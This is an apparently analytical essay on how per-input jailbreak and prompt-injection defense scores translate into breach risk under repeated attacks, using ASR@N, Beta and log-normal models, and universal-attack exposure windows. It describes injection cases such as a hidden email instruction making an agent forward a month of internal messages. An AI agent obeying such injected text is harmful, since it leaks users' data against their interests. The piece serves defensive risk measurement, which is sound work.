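# From per-input defense accuracy to system-level risk under repeated attacks on AI systems

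## What a defense score measures and what a deployer needs to know

Large language models answer questions and write text and code. When a company connects one to email, a browser or a payment system, the model can also act for its user and is called an agent. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as give instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the model will read, to make the model act against the user's interests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

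Definitions of prompt injection vary a little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes "direct" injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. These are closely related to jailbreaks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group from several AI companies and British and American government institutes, studied "indirect" injections, which can reach an agent whenever it reads outside emails, documents or code. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that the security organization OWASP still ranks prompt injection the top risk for applications built on language models. Because there are few incidents to count, a company that wants to know its own exposure has to start from tests.

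The defenses those tests probe usually come in layers. Developers train the model itself to refuse, and they add guard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block what they flag. In a September 2026 post on preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI described both layers, plus offline detection of abuse. Developers can also limit what an agent may do, so that an agent that obeys an injected instruction still cannot, for example, send money without its owner's approval. OpenAI's policy tells its agents to get the user's approval before certain messages or purchases, and in its coding tool a second model can veto risky commands. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in some products adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out.

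### How a test produces a score

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the procedure that produces a published score. Testers collect harmful requests. An attack method rewrites each request, for example by framing it as a role-play. The target system responds, and a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the response gives the attacker what he wanted.

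A recent example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Eight open-weight models received 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm, first in plain form and then transformed by known jailbreak techniques. A panel of language models, calibrated against human labels, judged the answers. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% under attack.

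A defense score can change with the judge, the attacker or the target, even if the model stays the same. The judges in the MLCommons test tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The attacker in that test sends a single prompt, whereas OpenAI also tests against attackers that adjust to the model's replies. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, so those scores describe one layer of the defense. When Anthropic tested browser agents running Fable 5.1, injection attempts succeeded 2.64% of the time with the safeguards off and never with the full set on. A system that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so Maple and colleagues want safety scores read alongside capability scores.

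### What "99% blocked" counts

Suppose a vendor advertises that its defense blocks 99% of attacks. Before using that number, a buyer needs to know 99% of what.

An attacker's goal is a specific harmful outcome, such as one forbidden answer or one leaked file. An attempt is one hostile input sent to a system in pursuit of that goal, and a breach is an attempt that achieves it. The attack success rate (ASR) can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that attackers achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates are usually shares of goals, not attempts, despite the name.

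The share of attempts a defense stops can be much higher than the share of goals it protects. Anthropic reports both for an automated attacker that the security firm Gray Swan built to plant injections in coding tasks. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and each scenario amounts to one goal. Against Claude Opus 5 with probes switched on, 0.39% of attempts succeeded, or about 31 out of 8,000, and they were spread across 11 of the 40 scenarios. The defense therefore stopped 99.6% of attempts but protected only 72.5% of goals.

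An attack success rate over goals is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed per goal. ASR@1 is the share of goals that attackers achieve in a single attempt, and ASR@N is the share they achieve at least once within N attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark of injections that had worked across many models, Anthropic reports an ASR@1 of 0.4%, an ASR@10 of 3.6% and an ASR@15 of 4.8% for Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injection queries in an internal test, and that attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts per scenario on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure can be derived from the other, but a reader who saw only the 99.79% would think the model much more secure than one who saw both.

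Even with N fixed, the measured success rate depends on the rule for combining attempts. ASR@N counts a goal as achieved if any attempt works, which is the measure a defender worried about a breach needs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this with a rule that requires every attempt to work, which suits someone who wants to know whether an attack is reliable. Adding attempts can raise the first rate but not lower it, and the reverse is true of the second.

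The 99% may also be a percentage of test prompts, and prompts can differ only in wording. If 990 of 1,000 test prompts are rewordings of one attack, a defense that stops only that attack scores 99%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that a large set of test attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and that training agents on more injections had left them easier to hijack.

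### From a score to a number of breaches

Take the most convenient reading, in which 99% is a share of attempts, and put it to work. A service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day. One in 1,000 is hostile, and the defense stops 99% of the hostile ones. Then

expected breaches per day = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10.

"Expected" here means that ten is the average over many such days, and a particular day may bring six or fifteen. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability to estimate incidents from test results. It shows that the estimate depends on what the tester counts as a failure, by computing it for harmful responses only, then adding any other failure to refuse, and then adding gibberish. A deployer who uses another tester's failure rate therefore has to use the same definition of failure.

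A deployer might want to know the rate of breaches (here, ten a day), the probability of at least one breach in some period, and the harm that each breach does.

The expected number of breaches and the probability of at least one are easy to confuse, but clustering strongly affects the probability and leaves the expected number unchanged. Suppose each of the day's 1,000 hostile attempts has an independent 1% chance of success. The average is ten breaches a day, and only about one day in 23,000 passes without any. Now suppose the defense stops everything on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day attackers share a trick that beats it every time. That day brings 1,000 breaches, so the average is still ten a day and the defense still stops 99% of attempts overall, but the chance of a breach on any given day is only 1%.

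*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) directly calculates that probability, the chance that at least one prompt in a stream produces a jailbreak. It assumes that each prompt is hostile with some fixed probability. It treats separately the case where every hostile prompt pursues a new, randomly drawn goal and the case where they all pursue the same goal.

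### Many small harms, or one large one

Which quantity to use depends on the harm. If a breach means that a shop's chatbot grants a $20 refund it should have refused, the shop should use the expected number of breaches. An average of ten breaches a day costs $200 a day, which the shop can compare with the price of a better defense. Because the losses average out over time, the owner has little reason to care whether any particular day was free of breaches.

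If one breach could wipe a hospital's records, the deployer needs to know the probability of at least one breach over the life of the deployment. The average number of breaches is the wrong measure because the first breach does nearly all the damage. A daily probability understates the risk: in the clustered case above, a 1% chance of a breach per day becomes about 97% over a year if the days are independent of each other. If individual attempts succeed independently, a breach is almost certain on the first day. Stopping 99% of attempts is therefore inadequate when the attacker's goal is catastrophic and the volume of attack is this high.

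The expected number of breaches is still useful as an upper bound on the probability of at least one breach, because every period with a breach adds at least one to the count. If a deployer can show that the expected number of catastrophic breaches over the system's life is 0.001, the chance of any is at most 0.1%. The bound is uninformative once the expected number reaches one, because no probability can exceed one.

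Maple and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with the severity of its consequences. An attack success rate covers only the likelihood, so severity has to be assessed separately. Pooling different attack goals into one rate makes this worse, because the goals that are easiest to achieve may be the least harmful. When Anthropic manually reviewed the successful attacks on its browser agents, it found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Where a mistake is permanent, some people disregard averages. Maple and colleagues decided which of their results were safe to publish by considering the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one, because they could not take a publication back. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) is similarly cautious about agents. Commenting on a case in which 6,000 injection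 attempts had failed, he still advised against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

### What the ten breaches take for granted

The arithmetic in the example is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The example assumes that the deployer knows the hostile share, and its figure of one in 1,000 is invented. A real deployer sees the attacks that the defense flagged and those that someone later reported, but may never learn of the rest. The number of breaches is proportional to the hostile share, so a share of one in 10,000 gives one breach a day, and one in 100 gives a hundred. Test sets can't be used to estimate the hostile share, because testers choose what goes into them.

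The example also assumes that real attempts resemble the test. Real attempts may be easier to stop, since OpenAI warns that results on prompts designed to break its earlier models do not represent how those models perform on production traffic. They may also be harder to stop, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 cautions that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. A single success rate means very little without a description of the attacker, as Anthropic's September card shows. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its coding attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with probes, the share of successful attempts rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. In the example, those rates would mean about 4 and 182 breaches a day. Neither number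 is a forecast, because both attackers had trained on the scenarios used in the test, a setting that Anthropic considers highly permissive.

The example also assumes that attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts, since it gives the thousandth attempt of the day the same 1% chance of success as the first. The textbook formula for repeated attempts has the same weakness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that it assumes independent attempts with a fixed success probability. A person who has watched 50 attempts fail, and has some idea why, will use that knowledge to choose the next one.

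Finally, the example treats each success as a one-off, but attackers have every reason to reuse an attack that works. Injections are easy to reuse. Anthropic observes that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) followed players who attack one another's defenses by prompt injection. When a player was breached and didn't change the defense, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time. If that rate held for the service in the example, sending one working text another 500 times before anyone fixed the defense would add 275 breaches to the expected ten.

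## How success probability grows when one goal is attempted many times

The textbook formula for repeated attempts takes two lines to derive. Suppose an attacker wants one particular thing, such as the contents of one file, and each attempt obtains it with probability p. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and in every other case the attacker gets the file:

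chance of at least one breach in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, the probability of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63.4% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. When p is small, this probability depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of attempts. If a defense cuts p to a tenth, an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts has nearly the same chance of success as before.

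Using this formula to predict ASR@N for a whole test set requires two assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, which fails when attackers learn from earlier attempts or when a provider closes accounts after the fifth refusal. It also fails if a model always gives the same answer to the same text, because sending that text 100 times then amounts to one attempt. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a best-of-N score is meaningful only if the N attempts genuinely differ, and they found that the attempts in their own test setup did not.

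The other assumption is that every goal has the same p, which isn't true of any real test set. A model may write a rude limerick on the second attempt but refuse to help with a nerve agent for thousands of attempts, and averaging the two success rates leads to a surprisingly large error.

### Why the average rate overstates ASR@N

Write θ for the per-attempt success probability of one goal, and let it differ between goals. The textbook formula still holds for each goal separately, with θ in place of p. ASR@N is the average of the results:

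ASR@N = 1 − average over goals of (1 − θ)^N

Testers often publish only the average of θ, which is ASR@1. Putting that average into the textbook formula, 1 − (1 − θ)^N, gives too high a result whenever goals differ. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a downward-bending curve's values is never more than the curve's value at the average. The formula bends downward as a function of θ because its second derivative, −N(N − 1)(1 − θ)^(N−2), is negative for any N of two or more.

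The chance of breaking a goal in two attempts is 2θ − θ². If θ has mean m across goals, the mean of θ² is m² plus the variance of θ, so ASR@2 is 2m − m² minus that variance. The textbook formula gives 2m − m², so it overstates ASR@2 by the variance of θ across goals.

A second success on the same goal does not raise ASR@N. When some goals are easier than others, many of the successes fall on the easy ones, and the repeats gain the attacker nothing.

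Three populations of goals show how much this matters. Each has an average θ of 1%, so 100 attempts per goal produce one success per goal on average.

If every goal has θ = 1%, the textbook formula is correct and ASR@100 is 63.4%.

Now suppose that attacks on one goal in a hundred always succeed and attacks on the other 99 always fail. After 100 attempts per goal, the first goal has 100 successes and the others have none. ASR@100 is 1%, and it stays at 1% however many more attempts the attackers make.

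In an intermediate case, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β and an average of α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is again 1%, but the goals are very unequal. For about 2% of them, more than one attempt in ten succeeds, while for 52%, fewer than one in 10,000 does. ASR@100 is 21.7%, and ASR@1,000 is 37.3%.

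An ASR@1 of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 from 1% to 63%. A deployer who knows only the average ASR@1 can use the textbook figure, here 63%, as an upper bound if the attempts are independent, but cannot tell how far below it the actual ASR@100 is.

The bound can be loose enough to mislead a buyer. Zhang and colleagues tested two defenses of the same small model with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. At least one attempt succeeded on 12 goals against the defense that stopped 99.8% of attempts, and on 10 goals against the one that stopped 95.6%. The textbook formula, applied to these average rates, would give about 18 and 99 goals. The second defense let through some 20 times as many attempts, but they must have been concentrated on a small number of goals.

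The calculation a deployer needs also depends on what the attackers are after. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues, gives one formula for repeated attempts on a single goal and another for attempts that each pursue a new goal. If each attempt targets a new random goal, every attempt has the same 1% chance of success before the goal is known, so the paper's formula reduces to the textbook one with the average rate. In the Beta population, 100 such attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one breach, while 100 attempts on one random goal have a 22% chance of success. A company that fears any breach at all, from many attackers with different aims, should use the higher number.

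Testers who try to avoid the problem by measuring θ for each goal and putting each measured rate into the formula still get a biased estimate because of Jensen's inequality, but this time it is too low on average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, repeat an earlier warning about this bias. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a tester makes 100 attempts. About nine times in ten, the tester sees no success, records a rate of zero and predicts that no attack will ever succeed. Averaged over many such tests, the predicted chance of a breach within 1,000 attempts is 9.5%, while the true chance is 63%.

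The inequality also applies within a single goal, because some wordings of a request work better than others. Biroli (2026) proves in *Escaping Alignment* that drawing several answers to one randomly chosen wording is no more likely to produce a breach than drawing one answer to each of the same number of separately chosen wordings. A tester who reports N therefore has to say whether it counts wordings or answers.

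### The Beta-binomial law

The figures for the Beta population come from a formula that needs only a little calculus. The Beta distribution has density

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability one. To find the share of goals that survive N attempts, multiply this density by (1 − θ)^N and integrate from 0 to 1. The extra factor only raises the power of (1 − θ), from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

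1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, this becomes

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α). (When α is 1 it is exactly 1/(β + N), which makes the pattern easy to believe.) That gives the law that Feng and colleagues use for forecasting:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

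In the worked example, the first bracket is 1.252, so the law is 1 − 1.252 × N^(−0.1). It gives 21.0% at N = 100, where the exact value is 21.7%, and matches the exact value of 37.3% at N = 1,000. For smaller N, the paper replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which removes most of the remaining error and gives 21.7% at N = 100.

The same result follows from updating the distribution of θ after each failure. Before any attempt, the chance of success on a random goal is α/(α + β), or 1% in the example. After N straight failures, θ for that goal still follows a Beta distribution, but with β raised by N, so the chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + N). This chance drops to 0.09% after 100 failures and about 0.01% after 1,000. It falls because the goals still unbroken after many attempts are the hard ones, even though the defense has not improved. An observer of a long attack could easily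 mistake this sorting for a defense that adapts.

Under a power law, the unbroken share of goals is proportional to N^(−α), so it declines slowly when α is small. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many for α = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many for α = 0.1. In the Beta population, attackers need about 9,700 attempts per goal to break half the goals and about 95 billion to break 90%. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means risk grows rapidly with N, but their formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR correctly implies the opposite.

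### Why the hardest goals set the exponent

After N attempts, attackers have achieved almost all goals with θ well above 1/N and few of those with θ well below it. The share of goals not yet achieved is therefore roughly the share with θ below 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density behaves like θ^(α−1), and the area under that curve from 0 to 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). The rest of the distribution affects only the constant factor.

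ASR@1 is an average, so a few very easy goals can account for most of it. In the Beta population, the easiest fifth of the goals accounts for nearly all of the 1% ASR@1. The growth of ASR@N at large N depends instead on how many goals have success rates close to zero, and those goals contribute almost nothing to ASR@1.

This is why the ranking of two attacks can reverse as N grows. Suppose one attack's success rates follow the Beta population, and a weaker attack has a 0.5% chance on every goal. The Beta attack is twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt, and after 10 attempts it still leads, 7.0% to 4.9%. The weaker attack overtakes it at about the 27th attempt and leads by 39% to 22% at the 100th, because no goal is especially hard for it. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal in practice when they tested two jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method that was behind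 on single attempts was ahead by the 15th. A defender who uses ASR@1 alone to compare defenses or decide which attack to worry about may therefore rank them wrongly.

None of this depends on the Beta distribution. In earlier best-of-N experiments on jailbreaks and mathematics problems, −log(ASR@N) fell as a power of N. (When ASR@N is close to one, −log(ASR@N) is almost the same as the unbroken share.) Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this should be surprising, because the chance that any single goal survives N attempts is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially, far faster than a power law. When they checked 159 harmful requests and 128 mathematics problems individually, each one did behave exponentially, and the power law appeared only in the average.

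Their explanation is a pair of theorems. If the density of θ near zero is close to C × θ^(b−1) for some constants C and b, then −log(ASR@N) approaches C × Γ(b) × N^(−b). Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b in the average requires that kind of density near zero. The Beta law is the case where b = α. Around N attempts, goals with θ near 1/N are starting to succeed, while harder goals with smaller θ mostly still fail. Each goal's failure probability declines exponentially, but the rates differ, and the sum of these declines is much slower.

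Schaeffer and colleagues' appendix derives the exponent for other distributions of θ. A uniform distribution that starts at zero gives an exponent of exactly 1, as does any continuous distribution with a positive, finite density at zero. For an exponent below 1, the density has to rise without limit as θ approaches zero, which means that many goals are nearly unbreakable. The exponents fitted to jailbreak data on six commercial models from 2024 ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, which implies such a concentration in all six. For exponents in that range, once most goals have been broken, each further halving of the unbroken share takes between 4 and 15 times as many attempts. For a seventh model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, the unbroken share fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a concentration of nearly unbreakable goals, since attackers broke every test goal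 within the permitted number of attempts.

A power law is relatively good news for a defender facing very large N, because attackers' returns diminish steeply. It is less clear whether the pattern will hold for goals outside the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark builders produce it by choosing problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that follow a tidy law. Attackers choose their goals for other reasons. Feng and colleagues also caution that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, one model and one judge. A smaller concern is whether the attempts were independent, since the jailbreak data came from batches of 60 that stopped after a success. Schaeffer and colleagues regard the effect on their results as minor.

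### When every goal has some minimum chance of falling

The slow decline depends on there being goals with θ arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose instead that even the best-protected goal gives way with some minimum probability, θ_min. Then every goal's survival probability contains the factor (1 − θ_min)^N, which can be taken outside the average:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − θ_min)^N × average of [(1 − θ)/(1 − θ_min)]^N

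The average on the right behaves as before and can fall as a power of N. The factor in front falls exponentially, so for large N it mainly determines how fast the product shrinks.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) models the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts, when N is large, as C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN), where e^(−μ) is the probability that the safest goals survive one attempt. If μ is zero, this is a pure power law. If μ is positive, the curve looks like a power law at first and shifts to exponential decline once N is large compared with 1/μ.

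In their experiments, the form of the law depended on both the attack and the model. Plain repeated requests gave the slow power law. When the attacker added text that an algorithm had optimized to weaken refusals, a small Llama model with three billion parameters shifted to exponential decline, while a stronger OpenAI model kept the power law. Halder and colleagues call this attack prompt injection, although here the user is the attacker. In their interpretation, the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the safety training, and a strong enough attack leaves no goal completely safe.

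Even a very low minimum success probability per attempt, θ_min, can greatly increase risk over many attempts. If every goal in a Beta population gets an extra 0.1% chance per attempt, and β is adjusted to keep the average at 1%, ASR@100 rises only from 22% to 28%. At N = 10,000, ASR is 50% in the original population, but with the minimum, fewer than one goal in 10,000 remains unachieved. If attackers can make 10,000 attempts, whether θ_min is zero or 0.1% matters more to a defender than almost anything else about the distribution.

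An unreliable judge produces the same curve. If a judge wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as a breach, every goal appears to have at least a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and the measured ASR@N approaches 100% exponentially even for goals that no attempt achieves. Such errors can be common. In Biroli's experiments, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A person who checked samples of the flagged answers, without knowing which judge had flagged them, found that only 14% of those flagged by the first judge and 79% of those flagged by the second were harmful.

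Biroli also raises a more basic objection to the crossover, which is that every finite test set must eventually show one, even if the wider population of goals follows a power law forever. Once N is large enough that attackers can expect to have broken even the hardest goal in the set, that goal dominates the unbroken share, and its survival probability falls exponentially. To test this, Biroli measured the curve on random subsets of a set of 400 harmful requests. The crossover came later in larger subsets, as the objection implies. With the lenient judge and all 400 requests, it came at about 100 attempts, and with the stricter judge the fitted model put it at about 20,000.

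The two explanations call for different responses. A real minimum means that a persistent attacker will succeed on any goal, whereas a crossover that comes from a small test set is weak evidence about untested goals, some of which may be much harder than the hardest one tested. Biroli's subset test is a sensible way to distinguish the two, because a real minimum would keep the crossover in the same place as the test set grew. However, his evidence comes from Qwen models with a few billion parameters and a different attack from the one Halder and colleagues used, so it does not establish which explanation applies to their experiments.

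### When the exponent drifts

Biroli also rejects the fixed exponent. In his model, each goal has a barrier, E = −ln θ, so a goal with a 1% success rate has a barrier of 4.6. The barrier is the sum of two parts. One reflects the AI system's general tendency to refuse the request, and the other depends on how much random rewording can lower the barrier. Across goals, E is roughly normally distributed, so θ is roughly log-normal.

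The consequence for large N follows from the earlier argument about survivors. The goals still standing after N attempts are, roughly, those with θ below 1/N, which means those with barriers above log N. If barriers have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of that share is about −(log N − μ)²/(2σ²) once log N is well above the mean. The exponent of a power law is the slope of this logarithm against log N, with the sign reversed. Here the slope is

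(log N − μ) / σ²

which is not a constant. It rises steadily with log N, and each tenfold increase in attempts breaks a larger fraction of the remaining goals than the one before. The reason is that a normal distribution has thin tails. Goals with extremely high barriers do exist in the log-normal model, but they are much rarer than a Beta distribution fitted to the same data would suggest.

Biroli's full formula includes corrections that matter at moderate N. With the mean of 4.40 and standard deviation of 1.76 that he fitted to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent is about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. Making ten times as many attempts would leave about a third of the surviving goals unbroken at an exponent of 0.5, but only about 3% at 1.5. A defender who fitted a power law to the first 100 attempts and extended it would therefore underestimate how many goals later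 attempts would break. On the two models where Biroli ran 10,000 attempts per goal, a rising exponent matched the measured curves better than a fixed one.

Under this model, for a given mean barrier, a defense whose barriers vary widely across goals does better against very large N than one with uniform barriers, because a few goals end up with barriers that no realistic number of attempts will clear. The drawback is that attackers achieve the easy goals almost at once. Whether the trade is worth making depends on which goals are easy, since it suits a developer if they are rude limericks but would be disastrous if they included making a nerve agent.

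The study tested five open models with three to nine billion parameters. In most experiments, the attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside user cannot do. A smaller test with random changes to the text itself supported the same mathematical form. The statistical model covers only attempts drawn independently from one fixed source, so it does not apply to attackers who refine their attempts.

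### Goals that never break

Under the Beta and log-normal models, every goal falls if attackers continue long enough. Some goals may not. A filter may block the only output that would count as a breach, or an agent may lack permission to open the file in question. Feng and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a fraction π of goals has θ equal to zero, while the rest follow a Beta distribution as before:

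ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × {1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)}

Statisticians call a model zero-inflated when it includes a fraction π of goals that are closed, meaning that no attempt at them can succeed. ASR@N then can't exceed 1 − π, however large N becomes. An extreme case is the population in which one goal is always open and 99 are closed, so π = 0.99.

This is the most favorable of the models for a defender and the hardest to confirm, because failed attempts alone cannot establish that θ is zero. If 10,000 independent attempts at a goal all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that θ is below about 0.03%. If the true chance of success were 1 in 100,000 per attempt, all 10,000 attempts would still fail about nine times in ten, but an attacker who made a million attempts would almost certainly succeed. To claim that some goals are out of reach, a developer needs a reason based on the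 system's design, such as the missing permission, and has to be sure that the attacker cannot get around it.

The table compares all these populations. In each one θ averages 1%, or very nearly so for the log-normal, and attempts are independent.

| Population of goals | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal at 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One goal in a hundred always open, the rest closed | 1% | 1% | 1% |
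| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| Half the goals closed, the rest Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| Log-normal, median 0.14%, standard deviation of log θ equal to 2 | 27% | 64% | 91% |
| Beta(0.1, 11) plus a minimum of 0.1% per attempt | 28% | 77% | over 99.9% |

At 100 attempts, the plain Beta population, the log-normal and the population with a minimum have similar ASRs of 22%, 27% and 28%. With 159 goals, the size of the test set Feng and colleagues used, the standard error of an ASR near 25% is about 3.4 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell the three apart from a single measured ASR@100. At 10,000 attempts, half the goals in one population are still unbroken, compared with almost none in another. Spare attempts are best used on the goals that have not yet broken, because those results would distinguish the populations. A report that gives only ASR@100 omits what a reader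 needs to extrapolate to more attempts, namely how many successes each goal had and how many attempts the unbroken goals survived.

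## How attack volume, shared failures and retry limits change the expected number of breaches

A deployed system faces many attackers with many goals, and its owner has to add up the results. Number the hostile attempts in a day from 1 to N, and write p₁ for the chance that the first one succeeds, p₂ for the second, and so on. Then

expected breaches = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

This property, called linearity of expectation, holds whether or not the attempts are independent, because each attempt adds its own probability of success to the expected number of breaches. So the service with 1,000 hostile attempts a day, each with a 1% chance of success, averaged ten breaches a day with or without clustering.

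Correlation does change how far a given day can stray from the average. If every attempt has the same chance p, and every pair of attempts has the same correlation ρ, then

variance of the count = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The term in square brackets grows with N, so a correlation too small to notice between two attempts can dominate the variance for a thousand. At N = 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance eleven times as large as it would be if the attempts were independent. Such a correlation arises if the attackers' success rate varies from day to day around its 1% average with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

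If the daily rate follows a Beta distribution with that spread, about one day in eleven has no breaches, compared with one in 23,000 if attempts are independent. The worst day in a hundred brings about 48 breaches, compared with 18 under independence. A response team staffed to handle 18 breaches a day would have too few people on about one day in six.

### When attackers reuse what works

The expected number of breaches stays the same only if the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success stay the same. When attackers share an attack that works, later attempts become more likely to succeed, so the expected number of breaches rises.

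Suppose someone finds a universal attack, one method that works across many goals and accounts. Attackers use it u times a day in place of attempts that would have succeeded with probability p, and each use succeeds with probability s. The exposure window W is the time from the attack's first success to the fix that stops it. Then

extra breaches = u × (s − p) × W

When p is small, this is roughly the rate of successful use multiplied by the exposure window. If 200 of the service's 1,000 daily attempts switch to an attack that works half the time, breaches rise from 10 to 108 a day with the same number of attempts.

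The table gives expected breaches over a year for that service and for one with a much better defense, which stops 99.99% of fresh attempts. In every row except the first, attackers find four universal attacks at separate times during the year.

| Universal attacks and exposure window | Defense stops 99% of fresh attempts | Defense stops 99.99% of fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 3,650 | 37 |
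| Four, each fixed after 1 day | 4,042 | 436 |
| Four, each fixed after 7.6 days | 6,629 | 3,076 |
| Four, each fixed after 30 days | 15,410 | 12,034 |

Against independent attempts, the better defense cuts breaches to a hundredth. With four universal attacks that each work for 7.6 days before being fixed, it cuts them by about half, to 3,076. Fixing each attack within a day would reduce that to 436. A system that is harder to break would probably face fewer universal attacks, so the table slightly understates the benefit of the better defense. But a developer can't assume that the number of universal attacks falls in proportion to the success rate of ordinary ones.

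Reuse also makes a year with few breaches less reassuring. If universal attacks against the better defense appear at random, once every two years on average, the expected number of breaches is about 416 a year. About three years in five would have no such attack and only about 37 breaches. An owner who judged the system by one of those years would underestimate the average by a factor of about eleven.

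Real exposure windows are hard to measure. The 7.6-day window comes from ordinary software, where *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared public dates of exploitation and repair. In 59 cases, the evidence of a fix came after the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. The gap was a week or less in 27 of them and more than 90 days in three. The true windows could be longer or shorter, because most of these dates record when a flaw entered a catalog and when the first recorded fix appeared, which often came from a later distributor. The mean window matters more than the median for the expected count, and the mean can be much longer. The longest gap in this sample, 489 days, alone adds more than eight days to the mean.

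The expected number of breaches also depends on how fast attackers pick up new attacks. The prompt-injection game in *What Victims Take Away* showed players the full text of every attack against them. Within a week, players used 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.03% of comparable attacks they had not received. For the successful attacks, 81% of the reuse over two weeks came within the first day. Texts that attackers had received from others before first using them made up 8.9% of all attacks and 23.2% of successful ones.

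When a breached player changed the defense, the exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time, down from 86%. After most breaches the owner had stopped playing and changed nothing, so only 21% were followed by a changed defense within a week. I would not apply these percentages to a company's email agent, because they come from a game played in 2023 and 2024 with models that are now obsolete, and because the victim of an injected email may never see the text that did the damage. But the early burst of reuse suggests that the first day of an exposure window may be the most harmful.

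A constant rate of use is also a simplification. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a public jailbreak-sharing site to estimate when each prompt went "viral" and to simulate its use. If use builds to a peak in this way, a fix that arrives before the peak prevents most of the breaches. In *Rapid Response* (2024), protection depends on whether a developer can spot a new jailbreak and update the system before malicious users exploit it.

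Some harms leave more time to react. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) simulated a universal jailbreak against a hypothetical developer whose users need weeks or months of help to cause large-scale harm. Risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a promise to respond within one month was enough. The parameters were examples, and the simulation assumed that the jailbreak's release would not change how many people attempt the harm. If a working jailbreak attracts new attackers, the developer has less time. Clymer and colleagues also warn that a month is too slow for harms that take only a few days.

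### Why two layers rarely multiply

Developers stack safeguards in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. If the first layer misses a share q₁ of hostile inputs and the second misses q₂, then

chance that an input passes both = q₁ × q₂ + covariance of their failures

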